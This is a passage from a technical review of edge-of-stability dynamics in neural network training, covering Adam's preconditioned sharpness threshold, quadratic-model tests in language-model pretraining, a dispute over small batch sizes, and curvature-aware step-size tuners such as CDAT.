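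The two results may still be compatible. Noise spread over all the weights could have very little variance along one eigenvector, and the σ² measured in minibatch training includes variation in the Hessian as well as in the gradient at a fixed point. Adding noise only along the top eigenvector, with the variance measured in minibatch training, would test this more directly.

### Preconditioned sharpness and the threshold for Adam

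Adaptive optimizers give each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, ν, of its square, weight by weight. With decay rates β₁ and β₂, it updates

m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

ν′ = β₂ν + (1 − β₂)g²

w′ = w − ηP⁻¹m′

where P, the preconditioner, is a diagonal matrix with entries √ν′ + ε, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with large recent gradients take smaller steps relative to their gradient.

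Because P depends on past gradients, Adam does not follow a linear rule even on a quadratic. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues avoid this difficulty in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) by holding P fixed. In the rescaled weights P^(1/2)w, the update is then ordinary momentum on a quadratic with Hessian

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the preconditioned sharpness. Since m is a running average, its stability threshold is the one given earlier for that form of Polyak momentum:

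(2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

which is 38/η at the usual β₁ = 0.9. The decay rate β₂ doesn't appear, because P is fixed.

Suppose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 1 and preconditioner entries of 10 and 0.1. Both preconditioned curvatures are then 10. At η = 1 the threshold is 38, so training is stable even though the unscaled sharpness of 100 exceeds that threshold.

### Adam at its threshold

Cohen and colleagues first tested Adam with a fixed preconditioner taken from the middle of another run. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there. They then let the preconditioner adapt and trained a fully connected network on all of CIFAR-10 with full batches. The preconditioned sharpness again settled near the threshold for every η, β₁ and β₂ they tried, including β₂ = 0.9, where the preconditioner changes quickly and treating it as fixed should be least accurate. They found the same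 with three other image networks and with eight other adaptive optimizers or variants of Adam.

The unscaled sharpness, by contrast, often kept rising. At a small step size, each episode of instability produced large gradients, which increased ν and therefore P. The larger P brought the preconditioned sharpness back below the threshold without moving the weights to a flatter region. At a larger step size, the unscaled sharpness also fell, much as in a catapult.

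Adaptation can stop divergence even when the loss is exactly quadratic. Cohen and colleagues ran RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, on the loss ½x² at η = 2.2. Training diverges at this step size if ν, the moving average of squared gradients, is fixed at its starting value of 1. When ν was allowed to adapt, the oscillation grew only until the larger gradients had raised ν enough to shrink the effective step. Plain gradient descent lacks this way to recover, which doesn't depend on the cubic term of the loss.

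They also found an exception at extremely small step sizes, where the preconditioned sharpness stayed below the threshold. When they froze the preconditioner P at step 6,000 of one such run, the preconditioned sharpness quickly rose to the threshold, so adaptation must have been keeping it below the threshold. They suggest that momentum can produce large gradients even in stable training, which keeps P growing and offsets progressive sharpening.

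When a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet with minibatches, its preconditioned sharpness was lower at smaller batch sizes, just as the ordinary sharpness is in training without adaptation. In translation Transformers, the preconditioned sharpness first rose to the threshold of 38/η with batches of 10,240, and to slightly below it with batches of 1,024. It then fell along with the threshold as the step size η increased during warmup. Cai and colleagues extend mean-square stability to AdamW, which is Adam with a separate weight-decay term, by holding P fixed in the same way.

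*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) uses the frozen threshold to diagnose sudden jumps in the loss and recommends monitoring the curvature along the gradient to detect them early.

### A retest in 2026

In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a similar fully connected network with thirteen full-batch optimizers, each at five step sizes. They divided the measured curvature by the matching threshold, so the ratio should be 1 at the edge of stability.

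| Optimizer | Typical ratio to the threshold |
|---|---|
| Polyak momentum | 0.95 |
| Adam | 0.96 |
| AdamW | 0.97 |
| Gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62, rising with the step size |
| AdaGrad | 1.42 at η = 0.01, 21.07 at η = 0.1 |

The result for Adam is well supported. AdaGrad, which divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, does not match the 2022 finding that it settles at or just above its threshold. Because the ratio rises with the step size, the groups' choices of step size may explain part of the disagreement.

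Lee and Lee propose replacing the threshold test with the ratio

1 + ΔL/(η gᵀu)

where ΔL is the change in the loss and u is the update before multiplication by −η. This ratio was 1.002 for AdaGrad and 0.983 for gradient descent. It needs no Hessian-vector products, and in their timing test it took 5 milliseconds instead of 110. But, as with directional smoothness, a value near the threshold (here 1) is weak evidence about stability.

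At η = 0.1, the curvature along AdaGrad's steps was only about a twentieth of the preconditioned sharpness. This gap could not last on a quadratic with a fixed preconditioner. When the preconditioned sharpness is 21 times the threshold, the component along the top eigenvector grows about 41-fold per step and soon dominates the update. The frozen quadratic model therefore cannot explain how these runs kept training.

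### Other ways of measuring a step

Preconditioning changes how an optimizer measures the length of a step. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* extends this idea to any norm. Each step d minimizes

gᵀd + ‖d‖²/(2η)

which balances the decrease predicted from the slope against the length of the step. With ordinary length, this is gradient descent. If ‖d‖² is dᵀPd instead, it is preconditioned gradient descent, and the generalized sharpness defined earlier becomes the preconditioned sharpness. Whatever the norm, a step on a quadratic cannot raise the loss while the generalized sharpness is below 2/η.

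In the toy network with output ab, switching from gradient descent to ℓ∞-descent, which moves every weight by the same distance, halves the largest stable step size. At the perfect fit a = b = 1, every entry of the Hessian is 1 and the sharpness is 2. The generalized sharpness for ℓ∞-descent is the largest value of dᵀHd when the entries of d lie between −1 and 1, which is 4 here. If both weights start s above the fit, a step on the quadratic multiplies s by 1 − 4η, so ℓ∞-descent diverges for η above 0.5, although the ordinary rule would allow step sizes up to 1.

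The paper reports a similar mismatch on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. During ℓ∞-descent, the generalized sharpness levelled off near 2/η while the ordinary sharpness stayed well below that value. These measurements are less certain than those for gradient descent because finding the exact maximum for the ℓ∞ norm is computationally intractable in general. The paper instead searches from many random starting points, which can underestimate the maximum.

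Sign descent and Muon use normalized steps, whose length doesn't shrink with the gradient. For these methods, the one-step formula gives a limit of 2G/η, where G is the steepest slope over displacements of norm one. This limit falls toward zero as training approaches a minimum, so a constant step size eventually becomes too large.

### Optimizers as filters

Lee and Lee also derive a threshold for any optimizer that combines past gradients with fixed weights. If q₀ is the weight on the current gradient, q₁ on the previous one, and so on, define

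Q(z) = q₀ + q₁/z + q₂/z² + …

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, trying x(t) = zᵗ gives

z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0

Training on the quadratic is stable when every root z has absolute value below 1. For gradient descent and the usual forms of momentum, the first root to reach absolute value 1 does so at z = −1, where the error changes sign at every step. The threshold is 2/(ηQ(−1)), where Q(−1) measures how strongly the optimizer responds to gradients that alternate in sign. For Polyak momentum, Q(−1) = 1 − β + β² − … = 1/(1 + β), which gives the familiar threshold (2 + 2β)/η.

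Other filters can become unstable with a slower oscillation. Suppose each update uses the gradient from one step earlier, as can happen when several machines train one network without waiting for each other. Then Q(z) = 1/z and the equation becomes z² − z + ηλ = 0. Its roots reach absolute value 1 at ηλ = 1, so the delay halves the largest stable step size. At this threshold, the error repeats every six steps instead of every two.

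*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* tested the filter threshold on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, without adaptive preconditioning, using batches of 4,096 images. At small step sizes, the choice of filter hardly affected the final sharpness once the step size η was multiplied by Q(1), the filter's total weight on all gradients. At large step sizes, the sharpness was proportional to 1/η, and the constant of proportionality depended on the filter as predicted.

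In Lee and Lee's full-batch runs, the sharpness matched its threshold less closely. It settled at up to 2.65 times the threshold with a filter that combines two running averages, and at up to 1.58 times the threshold with quasi-hyperbolic momentum, which mixes the current gradient with a running average.

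## Tests of the quadratic model in language-model pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The networks are far larger than the one in the original switch experiment, and they train with minibatches and adaptive optimizers. In 2026, two groups ran versions of that experiment on language models. Meterez and colleagues found that a quadratic model could predict the loss for up to a tenth of a training run. Cai and colleagues found that the quadratic model diverged at every step size, even while real training was stable. These results differ mostly because the groups used different quadratics, but the groups do disagree about small batches.

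### Training on a local model for a tenth of the run

Meterez and colleagues trained a Transformer with 150 million weights, not counting its embedding tables, on 3 billion tokens of web text. They used batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, and tuned the step size separately for each batch size. The optimizer was Adam without weight decay. The step size rose during the first 10% of training and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

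They saved a checkpoint after every 10% of the tokens. From each checkpoint, they trained for another 10% using one of the two local models from the first section, either the linearized network with its true cross-entropy loss or the Gauss-Newton quadratic. The step-size schedule and everything else matched the original run, and Adam's preconditioner kept adapting.

To score a local model, they took a running average of the weights it had reached, put that average into the real network, and measured the loss on held-out text. Let L_ref be the real loss at the checkpoint, L_t the loss of the original run some time later, and L̂_t the real loss at the weights found with the local model. The two runs agree if

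|L̂_t − L_t| ≤ 0.1 |L_ref − L_t|

For example, if the original run lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.90, the other run has to end between 2.89 and 2.91. The table shows how long the agreement lasted from selected checkpoints, as a percentage of the whole training run. The maximum is 10%, the length of the window.

| Batch size | Local model | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
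|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearized network | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearized network | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearized network | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

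At batch size 1,024, the quadratic model held for 0.3% of training (about 9 optimizer steps) from the 10% checkpoint, 1.9% (about 54 steps) from the 50% checkpoint, and all of the remaining 10% (about 286 steps) from the 90% checkpoint. At batch size 1, it held for 9% of training (about 264,000 steps) from the 90% checkpoint.

The zeros may exaggerate the early failures. Just after a checkpoint the loss has hardly changed, so the allowed error is tiny and a little noise can exceed it. Still, the trend is strong at all three batch sizes.

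The linearized network usually stayed accurate for longer than the quadratic model. The two differ only in the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, which changes with the predicted probabilities in the linearized network but is fixed in the quadratic model. Some of the quadratic model's error in the middle of training therefore comes from the loss function rather than the network. Both models failed quickly early in training, so the network's nonlinearity must matter at that stage.

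The step-size schedule probably explains part of the late success. In the first window, the step size stays above 97% of its peak. In the last window, it falls from about 13% to 10% of its peak, so the weights can't move nearly as far from the expansion point. When Meterez and colleagues kept the step size constant after warmup, both local models tracked the real run very poorly. They suspect the edge of stability is involved. Their result is good evidence for the quadratic model near the end of a decaying schedule, but not for pretraining as a whole.

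### The edge of convexity

The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but the Hessian does. Cai and colleagues kept the Hessian and tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. Their GPT-style models had 43, 104, 344 and 787 million weights, and they trained them with AdamW. (Cai and colleagues had reported the same main conclusions for models of up to 1.7 billion weights in an earlier workshop version.)

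The paper defines saddleness as the size of the most negative eigenvalue divided by the largest positive one, after preconditioning. Training is at the edge of convexity when the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue but the saddleness is below 0.1. Its abstract says that this always occurs in pretraining, but the detailed counts are slightly weaker. For the three larger models at their three smallest peak step sizes, 26, 27 and 26 out of 30 checkpoints met the criterion. At very large step sizes, the saddleness sometimes exceeded 0.7.

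A saddleness of 0.1 sounds harmless, but the quadratic model grows along a direction of negative curvature at every step size, and momentum changes the rate of that growth without stopping it. Suppose that the largest preconditioned eigenvalue is at Adam's threshold of 38/η and that the preconditioner is frozen. The momentum recurrence then gives the following growth along the most negative eigenvector:

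| Saddleness | Growth per step | Growth over 50 steps | Growth over 286 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 3 × 10¹² | 10⁷¹ |
| 0.01 | 1.17 | 2,200 | 10¹⁹ |
| 0.001 | 1.03 | 4.4 | 4,800 |

The last column is the length of the 10% window at batch size 1,024. Even a saddleness of 0.001 would ruin a simulation that long unless the weights started with almost no error in the corresponding direction. For the same reason, a Hessian very close to the Gauss-Newton matrix can still give a completely different long-run prediction.

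### How real training escapes negative curvature

Real training avoids this growth partly because the loss stops following a downward parabola after a short distance, but there is no complete explanation. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* reported the poor match in a small image network trained on handwritten digits. Fitting a parabola to the true loss over a wider range gave a higher curvature than the Hessian did, especially in directions where the Hessian's curvature was negative.

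Directions of negative curvature also don't last. The same paper took the most negative eigenvector at step 2,500, measured the curvature along it throughout training, and found that it was positive at many other steps. Exponential growth needs the same direction to stay unstable for a long time. This is guaranteed in a frozen quadratic model, but apparently not in real training. The top eigenvectors were much more persistent.

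Both findings are consistent with gradient descent moving along a direction of negative curvature until the loss starts to curve upward, as it did in the toy network, but they come from one small network. Cai and colleagues do not offer a mechanism for language models. They did find that the Hessians of ten minibatches at the same checkpoint had similar top eigenvectors and almost perpendicular bottom ones, which shows why a single minibatch is a poor guide to negative curvature. This doesn't explain the escape, because the full Hessian still has its own negative direction.

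### The Hessian spectrum of a language model

The magnitude of the negative eigenvalues is also unclear. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found that at the end of training the negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones. The saddleness measurements also suggest that they are comparatively small. However, Meterez and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian were as large as the positive ones at batch size 64, and much larger at 1,024.

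They ran the Lanczos algorithm for 1,200 iterations, computing each Hessian-vector product over 10 million tokens. The largest negative eigenvalues came almost entirely from the first weight matrix in each feed-forward block. They suggest that nearly dead neurons are responsible. A neuron that is almost never active gets almost no gradient, so Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks toward zero for its weights. Dividing by the square root of that average then magnifies any curvature along those weights.

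If they are right, two choices by Cai and colleagues may have hidden these eigenvalues. They removed text containing rare tokens from the data used to measure curvature, which could leave such neurons inactive. They also started their search for the most negative eigenvalue from the optimizer's momentum, which is close to zero for weights that have had no recent gradient. Neither group has tested this explanation.

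In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) reported extremely large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They used only ten Lanczos iterations and short passages from WikiText-2, and they call the result only indicative because they did not know the model's training data.

The positive eigenvalues have a clearer structure. At batch sizes 1 and 64, Meterez and colleagues found a group of large eigenvalues about as numerous as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lie mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the network's final state into a score for each token. Below this group, the eigenvalues follow a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^−0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and i^−0.65 for the Hessian. This tail had the same shape at all three batch sizes, with or without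 Adam's preconditioner, and the spectrum changed little in the second half of training.

They also measured how much further the loss could fall along each eigenvector. On a quadratic with positive curvature, moving to the minimum along eigenvector i lowers the loss by gᵢ²/(2λᵢ), where gᵢ is the slope in that direction. At the end of training, this amount fell only as about i^−0.1 to i^−0.2 for the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix. Because there are millions of eigenvectors and the decline is so slow, nearly all the remaining improvement lies in flat directions rather than in the few sharpest ones, which determine the stability limit.

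### Raising the simulated step size

Growth under negative curvature hides any step-size limit set by positive curvature, so Cai and colleagues cancel the negative curvature before looking for that limit.

The method first estimates the most negative eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by I − a(A_B + cI), where A_B is the preconditioned Hessian of a fresh minibatch, with weight decay included, a is a small constant and c is a trial shift. On average, the vector grows if c is too small to cancel the negative curvature, so trying different values of c narrows down the size of the negative eigenvalue. Using fresh minibatches avoids the bias of using just one.

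They then add a quadratic penalty that raises every preconditioned eigenvalue by the estimated amount, which moves the most negative one to about zero. At a saddleness of 0.1, the penalty also raises the largest positive eigenvalue by 10%, which lowers the full-batch step-size limit by about 9%.

The last stage is a simulation. It starts at the checkpoint with the training run's momentum and a frozen preconditioner, and each step uses the quadratic model of the loss on a new minibatch. The simulation is repeated with the same minibatches at different step sizes, which range from 0.6 to 1.4 times the training step size in the comparison of model sizes. A simulation counts as divergent if it reaches a distance of 100,000 from the checkpoint within 50 steps, or within 25 for the larger models. Training counts as being at the edge of stability if the smallest divergent step size is within 10%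 of the one used in training.

At one checkpoint, simulations without the penalty showed no sharp change from stable to divergent as the step size increased. Simulations with the estimated penalty showed a clear boundary, which remained when the penalty was about 50% larger.

At the three smallest peak step sizes, 17 of 30 checkpoints were at the edge of stability in the 104-million-weight model, 18 of 30 in the 344-million-weight model and 19 of 30 in the 787-million-weight model. Larger peak step sizes took training beyond the edge. At the largest peak, 0.04, the simulated limit on the step size averaged about a tenth of the real step size, and the final loss was worse.

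A run can exceed the limit and still train well. The largest model trained best with a peak step size of 0.0025. At that peak and the four larger ones, the actual step size was more than 10% above the limit at 44 of 50 checkpoints. The four larger peaks account for 40 of the 50, so the best run must have been more than 10% above its limit at no fewer than four of its ten checkpoints.

Lowering the step size can take training off the edge of stability for the rest of the run. In the smallest model, Cai and colleagues cut a step size of 0.002 to 60%, 45% or 30% of its value partway through training. Eight of the nine checkpoints before each cut were at the edge, and none of the later ones were. After a smaller cut, to 70%, the number of later checkpoints at the edge depended on the peak step size: 26 of 36 for a peak of 0.008, 7 for 0.004 and none for 0.0005. In the small image networks of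 Cohen and colleagues, sharpness quickly climbed to the new threshold after a cut, but in this model it didn't always reach the threshold before training ended.

Small batches were the other exception. At batch sizes of 512 and 1,024, the 43-million-weight model stayed near the edge for most of training. At a batch size of 256, it was near the edge only at the first few checkpoints, and from step 3,600 onward the simulations did not diverge at any of the step sizes tried.

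Cai and colleagues compared the batch size at which the edge appears with the critical batch size, which they define as the largest that keeps the final loss within 0.3% of the best. The correlation across five text datasets was 0.95, which is suggestive at best with so few points.

### Changing the step size and batch size together

A quadratic can become unstable under minibatch training because the step is too large for the sharpest direction, or because the curvature varies too much between batches. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, with a mean curvature of 10 and a variance of 900, the mean-square condition is

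5η + 45η/B < 1

The second term comes from sampling noise and depends only on the ratio of step size to batch size. At the limit for B = 1, it makes up 90% of the total. For B = 1,000, it makes up less than 1%.

Changing the batch size and step size can therefore show whether noise or average curvature is the main cause of instability. If noise dominates, halving the batch size raises the risk of instability about as much as doubling the step size, and doubling both makes little difference. If average curvature dominates, the batch size hardly matters. Meterez and colleagues call the first case a stochastic edge of stability and the second a deterministic one.

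The experiments used a Gauss-Newton quadratic built around a running average of the weights. Stochastic gradient descent ran for 10% of the token budget with Adam's preconditioner held fixed. The step size and batch size were each multiplied by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, in every combination, with ten random orderings of the data for each. A batch size of 1 could not be reduced, so it was only increased or left unchanged. A run counted as divergent if its loss reached 100.

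For batch sizes 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and unstable settings followed a line of constant η/B, as expected if noise dominates. For batch size 1,024, the boundary depended only on the step size. Halving the training step size gave a stable run at every checkpoint, so the training step size was never more than twice the stable limit.

The results did not fully match the mean-square theory. Some stable combinations of step size and batch size became unstable when Meterez and colleagues halved both, which mean-square stability doesn't allow. They conclude that during some periods of training, typical runs stay bounded even though rare ones make the mean square grow, as in the one-dimensional run with nine examples per batch in the previous section.

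### The dispute over small batches

The two groups agree about batch size 1,024. At smaller sizes, one finds training near a stochastic edge and the other finds no edge.

| | Meterez and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Gauss-Newton matrix | Hessian with a penalty |
| Expansion point | Running average of the weights | Weights at the checkpoint |
| Simulated optimizer | Gradient descent with frozen preconditioner | AdamW with frozen preconditioner |
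| Length of simulation | 10% of the tokens | 25 or 50 steps |
| What they vary | Step size and batch size | Step size |
| Precision of "at the edge" | Within a factor of 2 | Within 10% |
| Small-batch result | Stochastic edge at 1 and 64 | No edge at 256 after early training |

Meterez and colleagues argue that the other group's simulations are too short. The other group runs 50 steps at batch size 256, or about 13 million tokens, while Meterez and colleagues run roughly 4,600 steps at batch size 64, or 300 million tokens. An error that grows by 1% per step becomes 1.6 times as large in 50 steps but more than 10¹⁹ times as large in 4,600. They add that a test which changes only the step size can't distinguish noise-driven from deterministic instability. They were responding to the workshop version of the other group's paper, and the October 2026 version does not cite their response.

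This objection is weak for large batches. With β₁ = 0.9, oscillations on a full-batch quadratic 2% above Adam's threshold grow by about 26% per step, enough to go from a length of 1 to 100,000 in 50 steps. But growth driven by noise can be much slower, and it can depend on rare batches that a single simulation never draws.

Cai and colleagues define their limit by mean-square stability and draw a fresh minibatch at every simulated step, so their test does include sampling noise. At batch size 256, raising the step size still produced no divergence. They think the edge of stability appears only above a threshold batch size, and the link with the critical batch size supports this. But if noise dominates training below the critical batch size, a short test that misses noise-driven instability would also stop finding an edge at about that size, so the link fits either explanation.

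Part of the dispute may only be over what "at the edge" means. A run whose step size is 60% of its limit is at the edge if that means within a factor of two of the limit, but not if it means within 10%. In simulation, the run would diverge only when the step size reached about 1.67 times the real one, so a test that stops at 1.4 times would not show divergence.

Meterez and colleagues tuned the step size at each batch size, while Cai and colleagues scaled it with the square root of the batch size, which lowers it from 0.002 at batch size 512 to about 0.0014 at 256. If that step size is too small, their run at 256 would be farther from its limit than a run with a tuned step size.

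Filtering the data could matter even more. Meterez and colleagues removed the 1% of sequences with the largest preconditioned curvature, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after one huge spike. Cai and colleagues removed the 5.7% of sequences that had rare tokens or many repeats of an uncommon token. Both choices were sensible, because a frozen preconditioner can't adjust when a token reappears after a long absence, so the simulation takes an unrealistically large step. But when batches are small, a few very sharp examples can determine the stability limit, so the position of the stochastic edge depends on how many of them the filter removes.

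The evidence for a stochastic edge is stronger at batch sizes 1 and 64 than at 256, where the question is still open. Only Meterez and colleagues report detailed tests at the two smaller sizes, and their simulations there are long enough to reveal slow growth. Running both tests on the same checkpoints, with the same filtered data and number of tokens, would do much to settle the question at 256.

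### Accurate predictions at the stability limit

The same group found its quadratic both accurate and close to divergence, and the example with eigenvalues 20 and 1 shows how this can happen. At η = 0.1, exactly the threshold, an error along the sharp direction changes sign at every step but keeps its size. Suppose a real network behaves the same way because self-stabilization holds its oscillation at 0.05. The quadratic then correctly predicts that the oscillation adds a constant 0.025 to the loss, and that the error along the flat direction shrinks by 10% per step, reducing its contribution to the loss from 0.5 to 0.007 in 20 steps.

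If the step size were 2% larger, the real network would train almost the same way, because self-stabilization would still control the oscillation. On the quadratic, the oscillation would grow by 4% per step and add 64 to the loss after 100 steps. The quadratic was accurate at the original step size because nearly all the progress came from the flat direction, where the step size was far below the stability limit. The measured spectrum suggests that language models are similar, with most of the remaining loss in flat directions.

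The prediction test of Meterez and colleagues was also less demanding than their stability test. They evaluated an average of recent weights, which cancels much of the oscillation. Adam's preconditioner kept adapting, so it could shrink the steps if the gradients grew. The cosine schedule reduced the step size during each window, which moved the quadratic away from its stability limit. Good prediction in that test therefore doesn't mean that a quadratic with a frozen preconditioner and a constant step size would have stayed stable for as long.

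### Critical sharpness and a 7-billion-weight model

Hessian-vector products are hard to compute in the largest training runs, partly because fast attention software such as FlashAttention usually doesn't support second derivatives. Kalra and colleagues avoid these products by using the measure mentioned earlier, which they call critical sharpness. It is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss.

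The search for η_c starts from a guess and doubles or halves it until one step size lowers the loss and twice that step size raises it. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint of the interval between them, narrowing the interval until its ends are within about 6% of each other. Each test is a forward pass, which computes the loss but no gradient. Using the previous measurement of η_c as the initial guess keeps the search short.

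On a quadratic with Hessian H, critical sharpness is uᵀHu/(uᵀg), where g is the gradient and the update moves the weights by −ηu. For gradient descent, this is the curvature along the gradient, which is at most the sharpness and can be far below it. For an adaptive optimizer without momentum, the upper limit is the preconditioned sharpness. Critical sharpness takes little compute to measure and indicates whether the next step will raise the loss, but it is an imperfect substitute for the largest eigenvalue.

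Kalra and colleagues compared preconditioned sharpness and critical sharpness in GPT-style models trained with AdamW. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warmup, stayed at the stability threshold while the step size was constant, and rose when the step size decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern, except that it oscillated below the threshold while the step size was constant.

The checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model span pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and a shorter stage on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Critical sharpness dropped rapidly at the start, then rose through the rest of both stages. The step size was falling for nearly all of that time, so the stability threshold was rising too. The rise in critical sharpness is good evidence that progressive sharpening occurs at this scale, but it doesn't by itself show how close the model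 was to the threshold.

With other optimizers, curvature along the step can behave differently from the largest curvature. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Muon without momentum in language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. In the 130-million-weight model, the curvature along the step reached its threshold, where the expected loss stops falling, before the generalized sharpness reached its own threshold of 2/η. Measuring only the curvature along the step would have put the model at the edge of stability too early.

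Critical sharpness can also be measured with the update computed on one dataset and the loss on another. Kalra and colleagues took the pretrained OLMo-2 model, computed updates from different mixtures of mathematics and original pretraining text, and measured how large a step they could take along each update before the loss on each task rose. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. A mixture with about 70% pretraining text allowed the largest step without raising the loss on any task.

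They then trained on each mixture for a billion tokens. About 60% pretraining text gave the best balance between scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For this one model, a measurement based on single steps gave a mixture close to the best one for a much longer run.

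## Choosing training steps from local curvature

Researchers have used the quadratic model to choose step sizes since at least the 1990s. A step size chosen this way is good for the next step but often poor over a whole run, because the step size affects how sharp the loss becomes later. The model has been more useful for choosing the direction of a step.

### The classical rules

Two rules for choosing the step size η follow from the sharpness S. The first keeps η below 2/S, the stability limit on a quadratic. The second sets η to 1/S, which maximizes the decrease that the descent lemma guarantees. Cohen and colleagues note that researchers often regard 1/S as ideal, although measuring the sharpness at every step takes too much computation to be practical.

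The 1/S rule is cautious because it allows for a gradient that lies entirely along the top eigenvector. A more precise rule uses the curvature along the actual update. If the optimizer moves the weights by −ηu, the one-step formula gives a change in the loss of −η gᵀu + ½η² uᵀHu. When uᵀHu is positive, this is a parabola in η with its lowest point at

η = gᵀu / (uᵀHu)

In *Stepping on the Edge*, Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) call this step size quadratically greedy. For gradient descent, it is 1 divided by the curvature along the gradient, so it is at least 1/S and can be far above 2/S. For example, on the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, with an error of 0.01 along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one, the greedy step size is 0.58, nearly six times the stability limit of 0.1. The step cuts the loss from 0.501 to 0.201 but makes the error along the sharp direction ten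 times larger, so the next greedy step size is only 0.052.

### Better steps, worse runs

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues tested the 1/S rule on the small tanh network of the switch experiment. One run updated the step size to 1/S at every step, and another kept it fixed at 1/S₀, where S₀ was the sharpness at initialization. The fixed-step run trained faster, even though it soon became unstable and its loss often rose. In the other run, progressive sharpening kept shrinking the step size. Step sizes of 1.9/S and 1.9/S₀ gave the same result, but they tested only this network.

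Roulet and colleagues found the same problem in a wider range of settings. They trained image classifiers and a small language model with full batches, using gradient descent or RMSProp. They compared tuned constant step sizes with two automatic tuners, the greedy rule and a line search, which tries a step size and shrinks it until the real loss falls enough. The line search was sometimes ahead early on, but both tuners fell behind the constant step size in the long run.

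In the gradient descent run examined most closely, the tuners cut the step size about a thousandfold as the sharpness rose, and ηS stayed just below 2. The gradient grew less than tenfold, so each step moved the weights roughly a hundredth as far as at the start, or less.

An inaccurate quadratic model can't be the main reason for this failure, because the line search uses the real loss. Roulet and colleagues also compared single steps from the same weights, using a network with one hidden layer. The greedy step lowered the loss more than a step twice as long, but always taking the longer step lowered the loss more over the whole run.

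### How greedy steps raise the sharpness

The self-stabilization equations explain how a step-size tuner can do better than a fixed step size at each step but worse over the whole run. With a fixed step size, the oscillation along the top eigenvector holds the sharpness near 2/η. Roulet and colleagues model a greedy tuner as one that keeps ηS at 1.9. Each step then multiplies the oscillation by −0.9, so it dies out and no longer opposes progressive sharpening. The sharpness rises, the tuner shortens the step, and the shorter step allows the sharpness to rise further.

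If progressive sharpening has a constant strength α, as in the earlier equations, the sharpness rises by ηα = 1.9α/S per step, and S² grows by about 3.8α. With the values from the worked cycle, α = 100 and S = 200, the sharpness would rise tenfold in about 10,400 steps and the step size would fall tenfold. (In practice α changes during training, so these numbers only illustrate the loop.)

On a linear model with squared loss, the curvature is constant, so this loop cannot start. Roulet and colleagues found that both tuners can work well on linear models.

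### A tuner that aims for the edge

Roulet and colleagues then designed a tuner called CDAT (Curvature Dynamics Aware Tuning), which multiplies the greedy step size by a constant σ. On the quadratic model, the step achieves a fraction σ(2 − σ) of the greatest possible decrease in loss, so σ = 2 gives no decrease.

| σ | Predicted decrease, as a share of the maximum | Typical result with full batches |
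|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Worse than a tuned constant step size |
| 1.9375 | 12% | Better than the constant |
| 2 | 0% | As good as the constant or better |
| 2.0625 | −13% (the loss rises) | Better than σ = 2 in all tests but one |
| 2.5 | −125% | Diverges |

For gradient descent on an exact quadratic, the loss would stay constant at σ = 2 and rise at every step at σ = 2.0625. The tuner's success at these settings therefore depends on terms the quadratic model leaves out. By the exact one-step formula, a step at σ = 2 lowers the real loss whenever the average curvature along the step is below the curvature at its start.

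CDAT also keeps self-stabilization working. If the oscillation along the top eigenvector shrinks, most of the gradient lies in flatter directions, so the curvature along the update is well below S. CDAT then sets the step size above 2/S, which makes the oscillation grow again. In one gradient descent run with σ near 2, the sharpness fell slightly over time instead of rising.

A step-size rule that ignores the direction of the update needs a different constant from one that accounts for it. Roulet and colleagues set the step size to σ/S, where S is the exact sharpness. This rule performed poorly with σ = 2 but could beat a constant step size with σ = 3.

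Preset schedules that raise and then lower the step size could beat CDAT even with full batches. In minibatch training, smaller batches had a smaller best σ, and at some batch sizes the greedy rule beat σ = 2. With Adam and minibatches, CDAT generally matched or trailed the alternatives. This kind of tuning may not require curvature, since Polyak step sizes, which equal the current loss divided by the squared length of the gradient, beat CDAT at σ = 2 in a full-batch test.

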